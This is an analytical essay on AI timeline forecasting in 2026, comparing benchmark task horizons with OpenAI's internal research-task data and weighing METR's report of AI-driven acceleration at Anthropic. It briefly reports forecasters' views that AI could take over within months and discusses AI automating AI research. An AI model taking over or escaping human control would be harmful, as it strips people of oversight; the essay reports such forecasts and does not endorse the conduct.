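Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters' more basic problem is that they measure AI on tests instead of real work. In OpenAI's data for July 2026, the research-task horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes, while *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours.

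OpenAI's figure comes from real tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. The company estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covered January to July, and a November update under the same title extended the data to October. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes from the newer data. He adjusted it upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, or tools that don't work. A similar chart from Google DeepMind implies about nine minutes.

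The *AI 2027* figure is a forecast on METR's scale, which is based on self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. For the newest models, Naam extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points has accompanied a doubling of the 80% horizon. The result is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast is too high by a factor of more than 100.

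Part of this gap comes from the units. METR uses the working times of programmers who are competent but often new to the code, and an expert who works on that code every day can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about three, which is fewer than two doublings.

An 80% success rate is also a harsh standard for real work. If one task in ten is impossible as written, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in four is impossible, even a perfect AI falls short. Someone has usually checked that a benchmark's tasks can be solved, but nobody checks a researcher's hurried request. Naam's adjustment should remove some of this effect, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

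The choice of 80% also has a large effect on how fast AI seems to be improving. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a fixed proportion whenever a task gets twice as long. Applying the same assumption to OpenAI's published success rates gives these rough estimates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
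| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which supports Naam's claim that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than forecast. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt found on METR's tasks in 2025. Closing a hundredfold gap would take less than three years at the faster rate and about ten at the slower one.

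The 50% figures are more trustworthy here because they are closer to the task lengths OpenAI reported, while the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks a tenth as long. The odds of success also fell less steeply with length in October than in March. One would expect this if more of the remaining failures came from problems such as unclear instructions, which can ruin short tasks as easily as long ones.

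OpenAI's data have other weaknesses. The September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that researchers may change which tasks they delegate as the agents improve. The data will understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit the agents.

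The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The forecasters had partly anticipated Naam's criticism. Naam acknowledges that they knew METR's tasks could differ greatly from real ones. Lifland originally required a task horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, which allows for a large difference. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also stopped relying mainly on the task horizon. METR is working on more realistic tests.

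Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason not to treat a nine-hour benchmark horizon as nine hours of a researcher's work, but it is much weaker evidence that AI's usefulness in research is growing slowly. An agent that fails half its tasks can save a lot of time if failures are quick to spot and a researcher can run 16 agents at once, as more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers did by mid-October.

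### How people reacted in November 2026

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and several prominent people quickly changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo, quoted in Mother Jones, was "scared, sad, and angry" that the intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that Greenblatt called his earlier view seriously wrong and now leans further towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

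Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these people should have changed their views months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid progress. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

Many sceptics kept their views. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam had argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's finding is evidence against that claim, but Naam replied that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had said in July that he would keep treating AI as a normal technology unless something like recursive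 self-improvement caused a sharp break.

OpenAI's November data also gave the sceptics some support. The leading models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025. That is 17% more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, whereas METR measured a near-doubling against Anthropic's past rate.

Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result, but he checked them and came away convinced. Then, on 22 November, his *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that people had taken the result too far. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Doubling the growth rate of experiment compute could by itself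 make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps Anthropic's staff. A sevenfold gain in individual speed, which he used in his first analysis, would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to individuals working about 1.3 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

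But the question compared current AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped somewhat, so the full benefit of AI is larger. Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is probably higher, though not by much. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, well below the doubling METR reported.

Toby Ord used a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for this, Ord finds that Anthropic's test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. In that case, both Greenblatt's forecast and the model that the AI Futures Project now thinks was wrong would have been roughly right.

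Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic didn't redact. That is true, but outsiders must then either rely on the data they can check, which fit a modest speed-up fairly well, or trust a stronger case they can't see. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the public debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, also criticised the lack of rigour, which they blamed partly on the redactions.

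METR's independence is also of some concern. It relies on Anthropic for access, and one of the report's authors received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it disclosed the offer and tightened its rules afterwards. Its team also hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. The report deserves considerable weight as the judgement of informed people, but less than published data would. Forecasters who shifted their predictions by several years because of this report alone probably shifted them too much.

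### Can a forecast be right for the wrong reasons?

Correcting the errors that critics found in the simpler *AI 2027* model moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. If such a coder does appear in August 2027, the uncorrected model will have been right because its errors happened to offset other inaccuracies, which would be no reason to trust its next forecast.

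The November update has a similar problem. One of its methods keeps only the existing model's simulations that match METR's estimate of the speed-up. Those simulations give a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But the model had given such a speed-up only a 4% chance, so its equations may be wrong. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that they were wrong, and that better equations would have given the speed-up a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, they should put the chance that the equations are wrong at about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

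They also used several simpler methods, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of AI's research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
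| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is less reassuring because the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals in 2026, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of these dates are too early for the same reason.

Critics can also be right by luck. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by 2028 because governments or companies slowed development, that won't show that experiments or data were a bottleneck. It won't show that the forecasters were wrong either, since they clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible.

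The reasons behind a forecast are therefore easier to test before its date arrives. If Anthropic's acceleration is mainly due to AI, other companies with similar models should speed up too, and OpenAI's yearly gain on the capabilities index should rise well above 16 points in 2027. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its rate should fall back towards that of its rivals.
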